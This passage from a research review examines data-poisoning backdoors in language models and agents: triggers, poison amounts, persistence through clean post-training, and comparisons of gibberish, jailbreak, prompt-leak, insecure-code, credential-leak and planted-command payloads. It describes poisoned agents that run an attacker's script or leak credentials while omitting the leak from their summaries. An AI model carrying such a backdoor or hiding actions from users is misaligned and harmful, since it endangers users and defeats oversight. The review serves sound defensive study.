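Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues have in mind a contractor who, like the annotator in the 2023 experiments, is a contributor. The annotator would have had to corrupt more than 2,000 conversations, which Rando and Tramèr themselves think might be impractical, but a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples might need only a few dozen.

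Ordinary users could also contribute poisoned data if a company trains on their feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this by planting false information rather than disabling refusals. With 200 of 2,000 preference pairs poisoned, the planted answer appeared in 5% of open-ended responses. That is a modest effect, and a jailbreak backdoor would have to change the model's behaviour much more broadly.

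The successful attacks on refusals all used poisoned post-training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues instead planted a jailbreak backdoor during pretraining, and it mostly did not persist through the later training stages.

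## Whether the planted behaviour survives later training

Few people use a model straight out of pretraining, so if clean post-training removes backdoors, poisoned web pages mainly threaten those who download raw pretrained models. If the backdoors survive, someone who can only publish web pages can change how a finished product behaves.

A backdoor planted in post-training data faces less clean training afterwards than one planted in pretraining data, but it may still have to survive a later stage of post-training or a customer's fine-tuning for a particular job.

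### How clean training can miss a backdoor or remove it

Clean data contains nothing that contradicts the planted response to a rare trigger phrase, so a model can learn everything its developer wants to teach it and still write gibberish after the phrase.

However, the weights that produce a backdoor usually also help produce ordinary answers, so training that changes those answers can weaken the backdoor by accident. This is probably most likely when the clean data covers the kinds of request that the payload affects. For example, safety training pairs thousands of harmful requests with refusals. A harmful request that contains a trigger is much like the others, so the model may learn to refuse it too. Clean examples that happen to contain a context trigger can also weaken the backdoor.

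A low attack success rate after post-training can mean either that the model has lost the link between trigger and payload, or that the link is still there but too weak to determine the output. A weak link matters because further training might strengthen it again, and tests of the model's answers can easily miss it.

### Four kinds of poison in five sizes of model

Zhang and colleagues tested their gibberish attack as part of a larger 2024 experiment on persistence. They pretrained models with about 600 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Each poisoned model was given one of four attacks, which took up 0.1% of its training tokens (100 million). In three of the attacks, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour certain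 products and assert certain falsehoods.

The clean post-training followed the published recipe for Llama 3, with supervised fine-tuning first and then direct preference optimisation on the same data. The fine-tuning used general conversations to make the models helpful and the preferred answers from Anthropic's public preference data to make them safe. Annotators had sometimes preferred an unsafe answer, so the team used an automatic classifier to remove such answers. The simulated attacker did not know how the developer would format conversations.

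The team called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both steps, compared with an unpoisoned model. Three of the four attacks did. Even a small effect could meet this definition, so the size of each effect matters more than the number of attacks that persisted.

The gibberish backdoor survived later training best. The finished chatbots produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, but no more often than unpoisoned chatbots did on prompts without it. The team repeated the whole process at lower poison rates only for this attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. The effect was still clear at 0.001% (one million poisoned tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

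Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors they planted with 250 documents survived post-training. Those documents held 420,000 tokens, which is between the amount above that planted a clearly persistent backdoor and the amount that did not. The two studies used documents of different lengths and trained their models for different times, so this comparison can't settle whether the backdoors would have survived. But it suggests that if they did survive, it would have been only narrowly.

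The second backdoor made a model repeat its prompt. The team measured the leak as

leakage = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the prompt,

where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the answer, with gaps allowed. They counted the best of ten answers, because an attacker can ask more than once. For comparison, they used a hand-written extraction attack on clean models. The backdoor leaked more than the hand-written attack in models above 1 billion parameters, and slightly less in the smallest model. Its advantage grew as the attacker sampled more answers.

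That comparison shows what an attacker would gain over a method that needs no poisoning, but it does not isolate the effect of the trigger. The leaked prompts were also ordinary instructions standing in for secret ones, so a commercial chatbot trained to keep its system prompt confidential might resist better.

Only the jailbreak backdoor failed. Zhang and colleagues gave the finished chatbots harmful requests with the trigger and used a classifier to judge the answers. The poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. The team concludes that conventional safety training overwrote the backdoor.

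"Overwrote" may be too strong a word, because the trigger still changed the output drastically, often making the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Some link to the trigger had evidently survived, although it was useless to anyone who wanted harmful answers. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to give a coherent answer to a harmful request, even if they had learned to give one when the trigger appeared. If so, a more capable model might keep a working jailbreak, and the negative result is poor evidence that safety training would remove it.

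The changes of belief that needed no trigger also lasted. The team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, wrote 50 questions about each pair, and kept 10 of those for testing. An attack succeeded on a question if the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to one favouring the alternative. After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choices more than the clean models did, for both products and facts. This test can detect small shifts in probability that a user would rarely notice in conversation, so it may overstate the practical effect.

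The experiment's biggest limitation is that its models had little training. They were copies of the OLMo family trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo training run. Before post-training, the clean models averaged between 47% and 51% on eight benchmarks, while the fully trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 63%. The largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest but hardly more capable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how persistence changes as models become more capable.

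### Clean training that ignores the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether their other backdoors survived later training. The first made a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model switch from English to German. They planted it near the end of pretraining with five batches of poisoned examples, then completed the normal training schedule with about 1,000 clean batches.

Attack success declined slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 100 clean batches to 1,000 would weaken the backdoor only about as much as going from 10 to 100. Accuracy on phrases resembling the trigger recovered quickly, as these phrases stopped activating the backdoor. The clean training made the backdoor weaker but also more precise, which would make it harder for a tester to find by accident.

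The rate of decline also varied with how the team had distributed the poison. Three versions of the model all had almost perfect attack success immediately after poisoning, but one version's success rate fell faster than another's at first and was higher after 3,000 steps. A high success rate just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long the backdoor lasts. The team did not try to explain the differences from only three cases.

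The second test used the backdoor that disabled refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This time, the researchers put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the attack's success rate had fallen almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

This looks very different from the team's main fine-tuning result, in which a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor even among 100,000 examples. The difference comes from the order of the data. In the main experiments, the poisoned examples were scattered at random, so the model kept training on new ones until near the end. Clean data hardly protected the model when it was mixed in with the poison, but a similar amount removed the backdoor when it came afterwards.

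The same distinction applies to the finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a gibberish backdoor. Those documents were also spread throughout pretraining. An attacker who poisons only the pretraining data cannot add new examples during post-training, so making a backdoor last may take more documents than planting it.

The result also counts against the idea that clean training must cover the same behaviour as the payload to remove a backdoor. The clean examples contained no harmful requests, yet training on them removed a backdoor that made the model answer such requests. Enough training apparently damaged the backdoor by accident to the point that it stopped working.

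### Training that corrects the payload

Souly and colleagues also tried to remove the German-switching backdoor. They wrote examples without the trigger in which the user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. The examples imitated safety training, in which a developer knows what kind of behaviour to discourage but not that a backdoor exists.

The team first used two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they had poisoned with 90 and 180 examples out of 10,000. Just 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought attack success below 30%, though not to zero.

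In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, training on 2,000 corrective examples reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted through poisoned pretraining data almost to zero. This happened whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 other examples. Post-training can therefore remove such a backdoor when the training happens to address the payload.

The test favoured the defender because the corrective examples targeted the payload directly. A real developer has many reasons to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but no particular reason to train it against answering in German or contacting one particular server. The researchers also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small number of weights, which might have made the GPT-3.5 backdoor unusually easy to remove.

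The corrective data was also only a small simulation of one part of post-training, with a harmless payload.

### A planted command in finished agents

The strongest evidence that pretraining poison can survive post-training comes from the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built in October 2026. The planted command is fixed, but it downloads and runs a script that the attacker can change at any time, so the backdoor could serve purposes the attacker had not thought of when poisoning the data.

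The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. Everything after pretraining was clean:

- supervised fine-tuning on about 130,000 examples, split evenly between command-line work and general requests, plus 15,000 safe answers to harmful requests;
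- direct preference optimisation on about 9,400 pairs of answers, also for safety;
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks.

The team then gave each agent about 1,000 new requests and let it try each one 32 times. The table shows the finished agents' average results across three random seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Parameters | Context trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Context trigger, per try | Phrase trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Phrase trigger, per try |
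|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

With the context trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in about half of all tries, so its high score does not depend on the generous 32-try measure. The phrase trigger produced the command in only about 4% of tries, even in its best run. If those successes had been spread evenly over the requests, about 73% of requests would have produced the command at least once. Only 20% did, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some of those requests.

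According to an AI judge that examined samples of the commands, 98.5% of those with the context trigger and 93.7% of those with the phrase trigger would have downloaded and run the script if entered as written.

The wording of the poison mattered greatly. The less conspicuous of two designs was stronger, and all the figures here come from it. The amount of poison also mattered, at least for the phrase trigger. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced the final success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%.

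### What the controls rule out

The team put an unpoisoned model of each size through the same training. None of these models produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

The phrase backdoor rarely took effect, but it was closely tied to its trigger. When the researchers removed the phrase from their test requests, the finished poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. The agents also never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests.

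The controls for the context trigger are less complete. The test requests asked the agent to set something up, and running a downloaded script can be a natural step in that job. The controls show that the agents did not run the attacker's script at random. But they did not include similar set-up requests without the trigger text, so they do not show how often an ordinary set-up request would lead an agent to run the script.

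The two triggers were also tested on different kinds of requests, which makes them harder to compare. The phrase-trigger tests used unrelated jobs, such as finding files or reading logs, and the team deliberately excluded downloads and installations. The attacker's command was therefore out of place in those tests, but it was plausible in the tests of the other trigger. Some of the gap between 10.5% and 92.7% may come from this difference in tasks rather than from the triggers. Testing both triggers on the same requests would be a fairer comparison.

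Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, they wrote exactly the expected command in 11.5% of ordinary tests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Exact matches understate ability because many commands have more than one correct form, but these agents were still far less capable than current commercial ones.

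### A backdoor that appeared during post-training

Attack success in these agents was usually low before post-training and rose during it. In 4-billion-parameter agents with the context trigger, the share of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 tries rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the phrase trigger, the share rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 13.8% after preference training and 10.5% after reinforcement learning.

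Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the test format. A pretrained model has not yet learned to respond to requests as an agent, so it seldom writes a usable command. Fine-tuning teaches it to write usable commands, and what it learned from the poisoned data can then affect which ones it writes.

A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore wrongly conclude that it had no backdoor. The experiment also can't measure how much of the backdoor fine-tuning erased, because it has no reliable success rate from before fine-tuning. The later stages are easier to interpret. Preference training made almost no difference to the success rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it only modestly in some cases.

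The post-training was clean but fairly light. Commercial developers use far more data and often add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on especially good text. Nobody knows whether this backdoor would survive that stage. The experiment also tested only a fixed command as the payload. Inserting a vulnerability that fits whatever program an agent is editing is harder to learn.

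### The dispute over persistence

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive standard safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data rather than by poisoning pretraining. Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with their own failed jailbreak. Souly and colleagues call the findings up to 2025 inconclusive.

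The stage at which the attacker plants the backdoor doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because backdoors planted by fine-tuning don't reliably survive either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested jailbreak backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models. Clean preference training reduced attack success almost to zero in all four, whether the developer used direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The paper describes the backdoors as deactivated rather than eliminated, so a weak link between trigger and behaviour may remain that normal tests don't reveal.

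Later training removed most of the backdoor from coding agents, but not all of it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) considered a supplier who gives a developer a model with a backdoor that sends a user's credentials to the attacker. The developer then trains the model on clean software tasks, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the backdoor worked in a single try on 100 test cases.

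| Parameters | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest largely unchanged. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the behaviour further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. In a second test, with the trigger placed earlier in the agent's work, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This is a difference of six cases in 100, which could be due to chance.

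The result for the largest model calls for some caution, because the model solved 33.7% of a set of real software problems before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards. A customer would probably have noticed such poor performance, and a backdoor in a model that had kept its skills might have behaved differently.

The agents in both studies kept whatever remained of their backdoors through reinforcement learning on practical tasks, probably because this kind of training only rewards or penalises what the model does. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never produces the payload and is never penalised for it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning*, reinforcement learning removed the visible effect of a jailbreak. Its prompts were harmful requests, so it could teach the model to refuse them even though the trigger was absent.

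Training on an unrelated task can leave much more of the backdoor intact. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor for leaking the system prompt still worked about 40% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without a backdoor, so its accuracy would have given the customer no reason to suspect one.

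The content of the later training only partly explains whether a backdoor survives, since harmless examples alone removed the jailbreak from Llama in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The amount of clean training, the strength of the original backdoor and the way the attacker planted it probably all matter. Results can also vary widely under the same procedure. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments in which a developer fine-tunes an agent to replace any unknown backdoor with a harmless, known one. This erased only about 56% of the original backdoors.

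A backdoor can also pass from a large model to a small one trained to imitate it, a process called distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that six existing backdoors worked less than 6% of the time in the small models, while one designed to transfer worked about 60% of the time. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome depends on the distillation data as well as on the larger model.

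### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues found that average attack success rose with model size for both triggers, and they expect the danger to be at least as great in the much larger models that companies sell. Within the range of sizes they tested, the evidence is fairly good for the context trigger, since the attack succeeded more often in the worst run at 4 billion parameters than in the best run at 1.7 billion. The evidence is weaker for the phrase trigger because the results for neighbouring sizes overlap. Both trends rest on three model sizes, the largest of which is small by current standards.

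Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, without a trigger in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After pretraining, the preference was about equally strong across model sizes, particularly at higher poison rates. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

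These findings do not directly contradict each other, because one study measured how often a finished agent issued a command and the other measured what fraction of an existing preference remained. Larger models may learn a rare link between a trigger and a command more easily, while their general preferences may also be easier to change. The ranges of model sizes tested also barely overlap. Testing whether the trigger makes the difference would require planting both kinds of poison in the same models and giving them the same post-training.

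The other studies leave it unclear whether larger models retain more of the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for prompt leakage. Among the three models that Zhan and colleagues tested as coding agents, the middle-sized one retained the most, but the largest also came from a newer generation with a different design, so the models differed in more than size.

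Very few outside researchers can afford to pretrain a large model, poison it and then put it through realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies could help by adding harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs at several poison rates, then testing whether the backdoors still work after all training is finished. A company would then learn how well its post-training removes a backdoor that it was not designed to remove.

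## How gibberish compares with the harmful behaviours

Anthropic writes in its 2025 summary of the gibberish experiments that earlier researchers had found code backdoors and guardrail bypasses "more difficult to achieve than denial of service attacks". If that is right, 250 documents may be close to the minimum for any backdoor, and the harmful ones would take more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gibberish result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading commercial model a complex way to leak data.

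Zhang and colleagues planted gibberish and jailbreak backdoors under the same conditions, and only the gibberish backdoor still worked after post-training. None of the code studies described above also planted gibberish, so they don't directly compare it with vulnerable code.

"More difficult" could mean any of four things:

- the behaviour needs more poisoned data;
- the payload appears less often when the trigger is present;
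- later clean training removes the behaviour more easily;
- researchers have more trouble measuring it.

A backdoor can be easy to plant but hard to make last. The jailbreak that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama took only a few dozen examples and worked almost every time, but it disappeared once they then trained the model on enough clean data. A behaviour that is hard to measure can also seem hard to plant only because few people have tried.

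### Results side by side

The table gives a main result from each of several studies. "Contributor" means an attacker who only adds data, and "supplier" means one who controls the training.

| Payload | Study | Training stage and attacker | Amount of poison | Parameters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Souly and colleagues | Pretraining only; contributor | 250 documents | 0.6–13 billion | Rise in average perplexity | Over 200 |
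| Gibberish | Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training; contributor | 0.1% | 0.6–7 billion | Share of answers that were gibberish | Up to 100% |
| Change of language | *Gaperon* | Pretraining; the model's own developers | 25,600 samples per trigger | 8 and 24 billion | Attack success rate | Over 98% |
| Jailbreak | Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training; contributor | 0.1% | 0.6–7 billion | Share of unsafe answers | No consistent rise |
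| Jailbreak | Rando and Tramèr | Preference data; contributor | 5% (2,127 conversations) | 7 and 13 billion | Average reward score | Clear effect |
| Jailbreak | Souly and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning; contributor | 100 of 1,000 examples | 8 billion | Attack success rate | 96% |
| Insecure code | Aghakhani and colleagues | Fine-tuning; contributor | 160 of 80,000 files | 350 million | At least 1 of 10 completions | 41.88% |
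| Insecure code | Tran and colleagues | Fine-tuning; supplier | Half of the poisoned training set | 32 billion | One completion | 90.9% |
| Leak of credentials | Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning; supplier | Half of the examples | 4 and 8 billion | One try | At least 99.6% |
| Planted command, phrase trigger | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training; contributor | 0.1% | 4 billion | At least 1 of 32 tries | 10.5% |
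| Planted command, context trigger | Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training; contributor | 0.1% | 4 billion | At least 1 of 32 tries | 92.7% |

Harmful payloads can be as reliable as gibberish. Insecure code, leaks and answers to harmful requests each appeared in more than 90% of triggered tests in at least one study. However, those three results come from fine-tuning, where the poison is introduced late in training and makes up a large part of the data. The weaker results mostly come from attacks through pretraining or reinforcement learning, or from attackers who supplied a tiny share of the fine-tuning files.

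The amount of poison needed also varies among the other payloads, by a factor of at least 25 even within fine-tuning. The jailbreak reached an 80% success rate on Llama with roughly 30 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to reach the same rate when they taught GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch from English to German. The leak that Pallakonda and colleagues planted never became reliable with fewer than 750 examples, and commonly did so only with about 1,000 or more.

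Factors other than the payload may explain some of this gap. The leak had a subtler trigger, the year in the system date, and the studies used different models and training methods. In the German experiments, changing one ordinary training setting raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90 with the same payload. None of these studies planted gibberish by fine-tuning, so they can't show whether it would need fewer examples than a jailbreak at that stage.

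### Half a million poisoned tokens

Two pretraining experiments used similar amounts of poisoned text for different payloads. The 250 gibberish documents held about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues added 2,500 documents with a phrase trigger to the training data of one 4-billion-parameter model. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the model's 100 billion training tokens.

The poison rates are similar too. At the ratio of training tokens to parameters used in the gibberish experiments, a model of that size would train on 80 billion tokens, and 250 gibberish documents would make up 0.0005% of them.

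The gibberish raised average perplexity by more than 200, but the attack on the finished agent rarely worked. With the trigger, the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of the 32,000 total tries (0.07%). It never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real but extremely weak.

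The two numbers are not strong evidence that gibberish needs less poison, because they come from different stages of training. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining, while the agent had gone through three further stages of clean training. The agent scored even lower before those stages, at 0.1% of prompts, but it had not yet learned to write usable commands, so there is no fair early score to compare with the gibberish.

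The measures can't be converted into each other either, because an average doesn't show how many continuations turned into gibberish. If normal text scored 20 and gibberish scored 2,000, one gibberish continuation in ten would raise a simple average by about 200.

The number of runs also matters. The gibberish backdoor worked in repeated runs at every model size, but the 1.4% comes from a single model. Another model, trained with 50,000 poisoned documents instead of 2,500, scored only 0.8%. The difference is probably chance, since more poison presumably didn't weaken the attack. The model with more poisoned documents also scored lower, at 0.4% against 1.7%, when the researchers moved the trigger to another place in the prompt, which suggests that the chance variation came from training rather than from the choice of test.

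It is also unclear whether to count poisoned tokens or poisoned documents. The gibberish documents were about eight times as long as the others, so the agent was trained on ten times as many poisoned documents for a similar number of tokens. If the number of documents matters more, the command looks even harder to plant than it does from the token counts.

### A closer match

A comparison at higher poison rates avoids several of these problems. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both pretrained models on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, tested them after clean post-training, and used the same public source of safety data. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison in two ways, one of which followed Zhang and colleagues' earlier approach.

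With that approach and a phrase trigger, gibberish appeared in up to 100% of answers. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, the planted command appeared on almost no prompts. Even with 32 tries, the highest rate in three runs was 0.1%. The models, web text and later training still differed, but the comparison is fairly good evidence that gibberish is easier to plant than a particular command when the attacker writes the poison in a similar way.

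How hard the command is to plant depends on how the poison is written. The other way of writing it raised the command's success rate with the phrase trigger to 10.5%. With the context trigger, the rate rose from 3.2% to 92.7%, with the same payload, model size and poison rate. A fair ranking of payloads needs to compare the best attack for each one, and nobody knows what those attacks are.

The order could also change as training continues. Halder and colleagues tested random text and a switch from English to French in the same pretraining setup, and found that the effect of each on the model's ordinary writing depended on the model's size and how far training had gone. They did not measure triggered behaviour, but it may well vary in the same way. If so, a ranking from the middle of one training run might not hold at the end of another.

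### Any nonsense will do

The most obvious reason gibberish would be easier is that the model has so little to get right. Souly and colleagues describe gibberish as a collapse in the distribution of the model's output. The model normally gives high probability to tokens that fit the prompt, but after the trigger it can ignore the prompt and spread the probability over almost any tokens. They contrast this with a targeted shift, in which the output changes in one respect but must still make sense.

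Writing insecure code is a demanding kind of targeted change in behaviour, because the model has to produce a program that still works but uses an insecure option where security matters.

A partly learned backdoor is much more useful for gibberish than for code. If a code payload needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly 90% of the time, the full payload would appear in only about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). The same errors would not weaken a gibberish attack, because any meaningless token would serve its purpose.

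The failed jailbreak from Zhang and colleagues shows how much this affects the score. In an example from their largest model, the answer began by agreeing to a harmful request and then repeated a meaningless phrase. A user would have found this answer as useless as gibberish, but it might not have passed the team's gibberish test, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

However, payloads other than gibberish can also be easy to plant. *Gaperon* planted a backdoor that makes models change language. The models were trained on trillions of tokens, and each poisoned sample appeared only once, yet the backdoor still worked more than 98% of the time in the larger models. A bilingual model can already write in the other language, so the backdoor only has to trigger the switch.

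Souly and colleagues also count some orderly outputs as collapses, including repeating the prompt and printing one fixed hostile sentence. Of the earlier payloads they list, they exclude only insecure code and false beliefs. By this reasoning, how much a payload has to adapt to the request may predict difficulty better than whether it is harmful. A prompt leak would then be close to gibberish in difficulty, which fits the fact that the prompt-leaking backdoor also survived post-training.

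### Does safety training explain the difference?

Safety training opposes a jailbreak backdoor directly but seldom contains a trigger for gibberish, which might explain why only the gibberish survived.

The argument is incomplete, because safety training doesn't contain the jailbreak trigger either. Nearly every clean example also shows the model giving a sensible answer, which is the opposite of gibberish. If training on untriggered requests can weaken a jailbreak backdoor, it's unclear why it wouldn't weaken a gibberish backdoor too.

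The difference may depend on how much clean training has to change the model. A pretrained model often complies with harmful requests, so teaching it to refuse them requires a large change, which may carry over to requests with the trigger. The same model already writes sensible text when the trigger is absent, so training on more sensible text changes it little and may leave its response to the trigger mostly intact.

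Souly and colleagues' removal of the German-switching backdoor fits this explanation, because they taught the model to answer German questions in English, a large change to its untriggered behaviour. But training on harmless examples alone also removed their jailbreak backdoor, so a model can lose a backdoor without training that directly opposes it. Nobody has tested the explanation by measuring how much clean training changes each behaviour.

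### Skill and model size

A harmful answer has to be coherent, and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained may not have been good enough to write one after the trigger. Souly and colleagues had far more success planting a jailbreak in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which was only slightly larger than the biggest of those models but much more fully trained. However, they planted it later, during fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the model's skill or the later poisoning made the difference.

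If models' lack of skill is the main obstacle, harmful payloads should get easier to plant as models improve, while gibberish stays about the same. The evidence so far is roughly consistent with this. The gibberish results barely changed from 2 billion to 13 billion parameters, but the planted command with the context trigger became far more common as the agents got larger. The gap may therefore be smaller in large models, and judging by small ones could lead us to underestimate an attacker's chances.

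A proper test would be to plant both payloads in models of the same size trained for different lengths of time. The gap should narrow as the models become more capable.

### The measurement problem

Souly and colleagues distinguish payloads that are already normal behaviour for the model when the attacker poisons it from those that are abnormal throughout training. A pretrained model doesn't yet refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak backdoor has no visible effect until after safety training. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage, so its effect is visible straight away.

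With gibberish, the team could test each of their 72 models repeatedly during pretraining and see when the backdoor appeared. To test a jailbreak at 20 points in each run, they would have had to put 1,440 copies through instruction and safety training. That extra training would make it very hard to collect the same timing evidence for jailbreaks.

The delay also makes a failed jailbreak hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned it and then lost it during safety training. With gibberish, a researcher can distinguish these cases by testing the model before and after post-training, but the early test is uninformative for a jailbreak.

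The problem is milder for vulnerable code. Anthropic says researchers can measure vulnerable code reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code. This matters less for models that already write code well, which several of the studies above started with.

Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for gibberish, their strongest attack. Nobody knows how little poison their prompt-leaking backdoor would have needed. Gibberish may need less poison than the harmful behaviours, but part of its apparent advantage arises because researchers have looked for its lower limit and not for the others.

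### Does the 92.7% result refute the claim?

The context-trigger result from Hu and colleagues is the best evidence that harmful behaviours can survive post-training, since running an attacker's script is far more dangerous than writing gibberish.

This result is much weaker evidence about how much poison is needed. It took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With the same kind of trigger, the finished agents never produced the command at the lower amounts the team tested, which were all 2,500 documents or fewer. An agent could therefore need hundreds or thousands of times as much poison as a model that writes gibberish.

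The payload was also unusually simple for something so harmful. The model had to produce essentially the same command every time, which is much closer to printing a fixed sentence than to writing new insecure code.

Fitting a vulnerability to each program would be harder, because the model would have to understand what the program does, find a suitable place for the flaw, use the program's own names and structure, and keep everything else working. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well.

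Most of the successful code attacks lie between these extremes. They taught a model to make one kind of mistake at one kind of decision, such as choosing an old encryption mode. The model had to fit the mistake into the surrounding code but did not have to invent a new flaw for each program.

The TrojanPuzzle experiments suggest that a backdoor may work less often when the model has to adapt the payload more, since the attack succeeded only about half as often when the model had to work out part of the insecure code for itself. But the attacker also hid the poison more thoroughly in that version, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the difficulty of adapting the payload.

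### A weaker backdoor can do more harm

Gibberish is easy to notice. A user who gets it will probably try again, complain or switch to another assistant. The operator can look for what the affected prompts have in common, and can end the problem by replacing the model.

Insecure code can go unnoticed for much longer than gibberish, and the flaw stays in the program after the company stops using the model. Tran and colleagues' poisoned model left out important input checks in only 5.8% of completions when the trigger was absent, compared with 3.4% for the original model, so a reviewer who tested it without the trigger would see little sign of the danger.

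A leak can be even less visible, because the finished work may contain no errors. When the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained leaked credentials, they also did what the user asked in 95% to 97% of cases. None of their replies mentioned the leak at the standard setting for the main tests.

The poisoned agents learned this silence from training on replies that described only the legitimate work, without any separate reward for secrecy. When the researchers showed the original model the same harmful action and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. Pallakonda and colleagues worry that users who start by checking every action will come to trust the agent, approve its actions automatically and read only its summaries. Those users would have no reason to change the stolen passwords.

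How long a backdoor goes unnoticed can matter more than how often it works. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 requests a day contain the trigger. If gibberish appears every time and the operator fixes it after one day, the attack ruins 1,000 answers. If a security flaw appears in 5% of programs but nobody notices for 200 days, the attack leaves 10,000 vulnerable programs. An attacker might therefore accept a payload that needs more poisoned data and works less often.

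A jailbreak is different because the person who sees the payload usually wanted it and so has no reason to report it, although the operator may find the conversation in its logs. The harm depends on what the answer helps the person do and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere.

Gibberish can also be a serious problem. It could stop an agent in the middle of urgent work, and a context trigger could aim it at particular people. Souly and colleagues point out that a trigger could be a feature of how people write, which might single out a social or economic group. The victims would see that the model had failed but might not realise that it was failing mainly for people like them.

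## Keeping poison out of the data and finding backdoors in models

A developer can try to keep poisoned text out of the training data, search the finished model for a backdoor, or limit the damage a payload can do. Keeping the poison out is harder when outsiders can reach more of the data.

### What outsiders could alter

Nearly every pretraining dataset includes Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the English version in the periodic copies that developers download. Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to work out how much of a whole dataset an attacker could reach. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the OLMo models, so the share is

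0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028,

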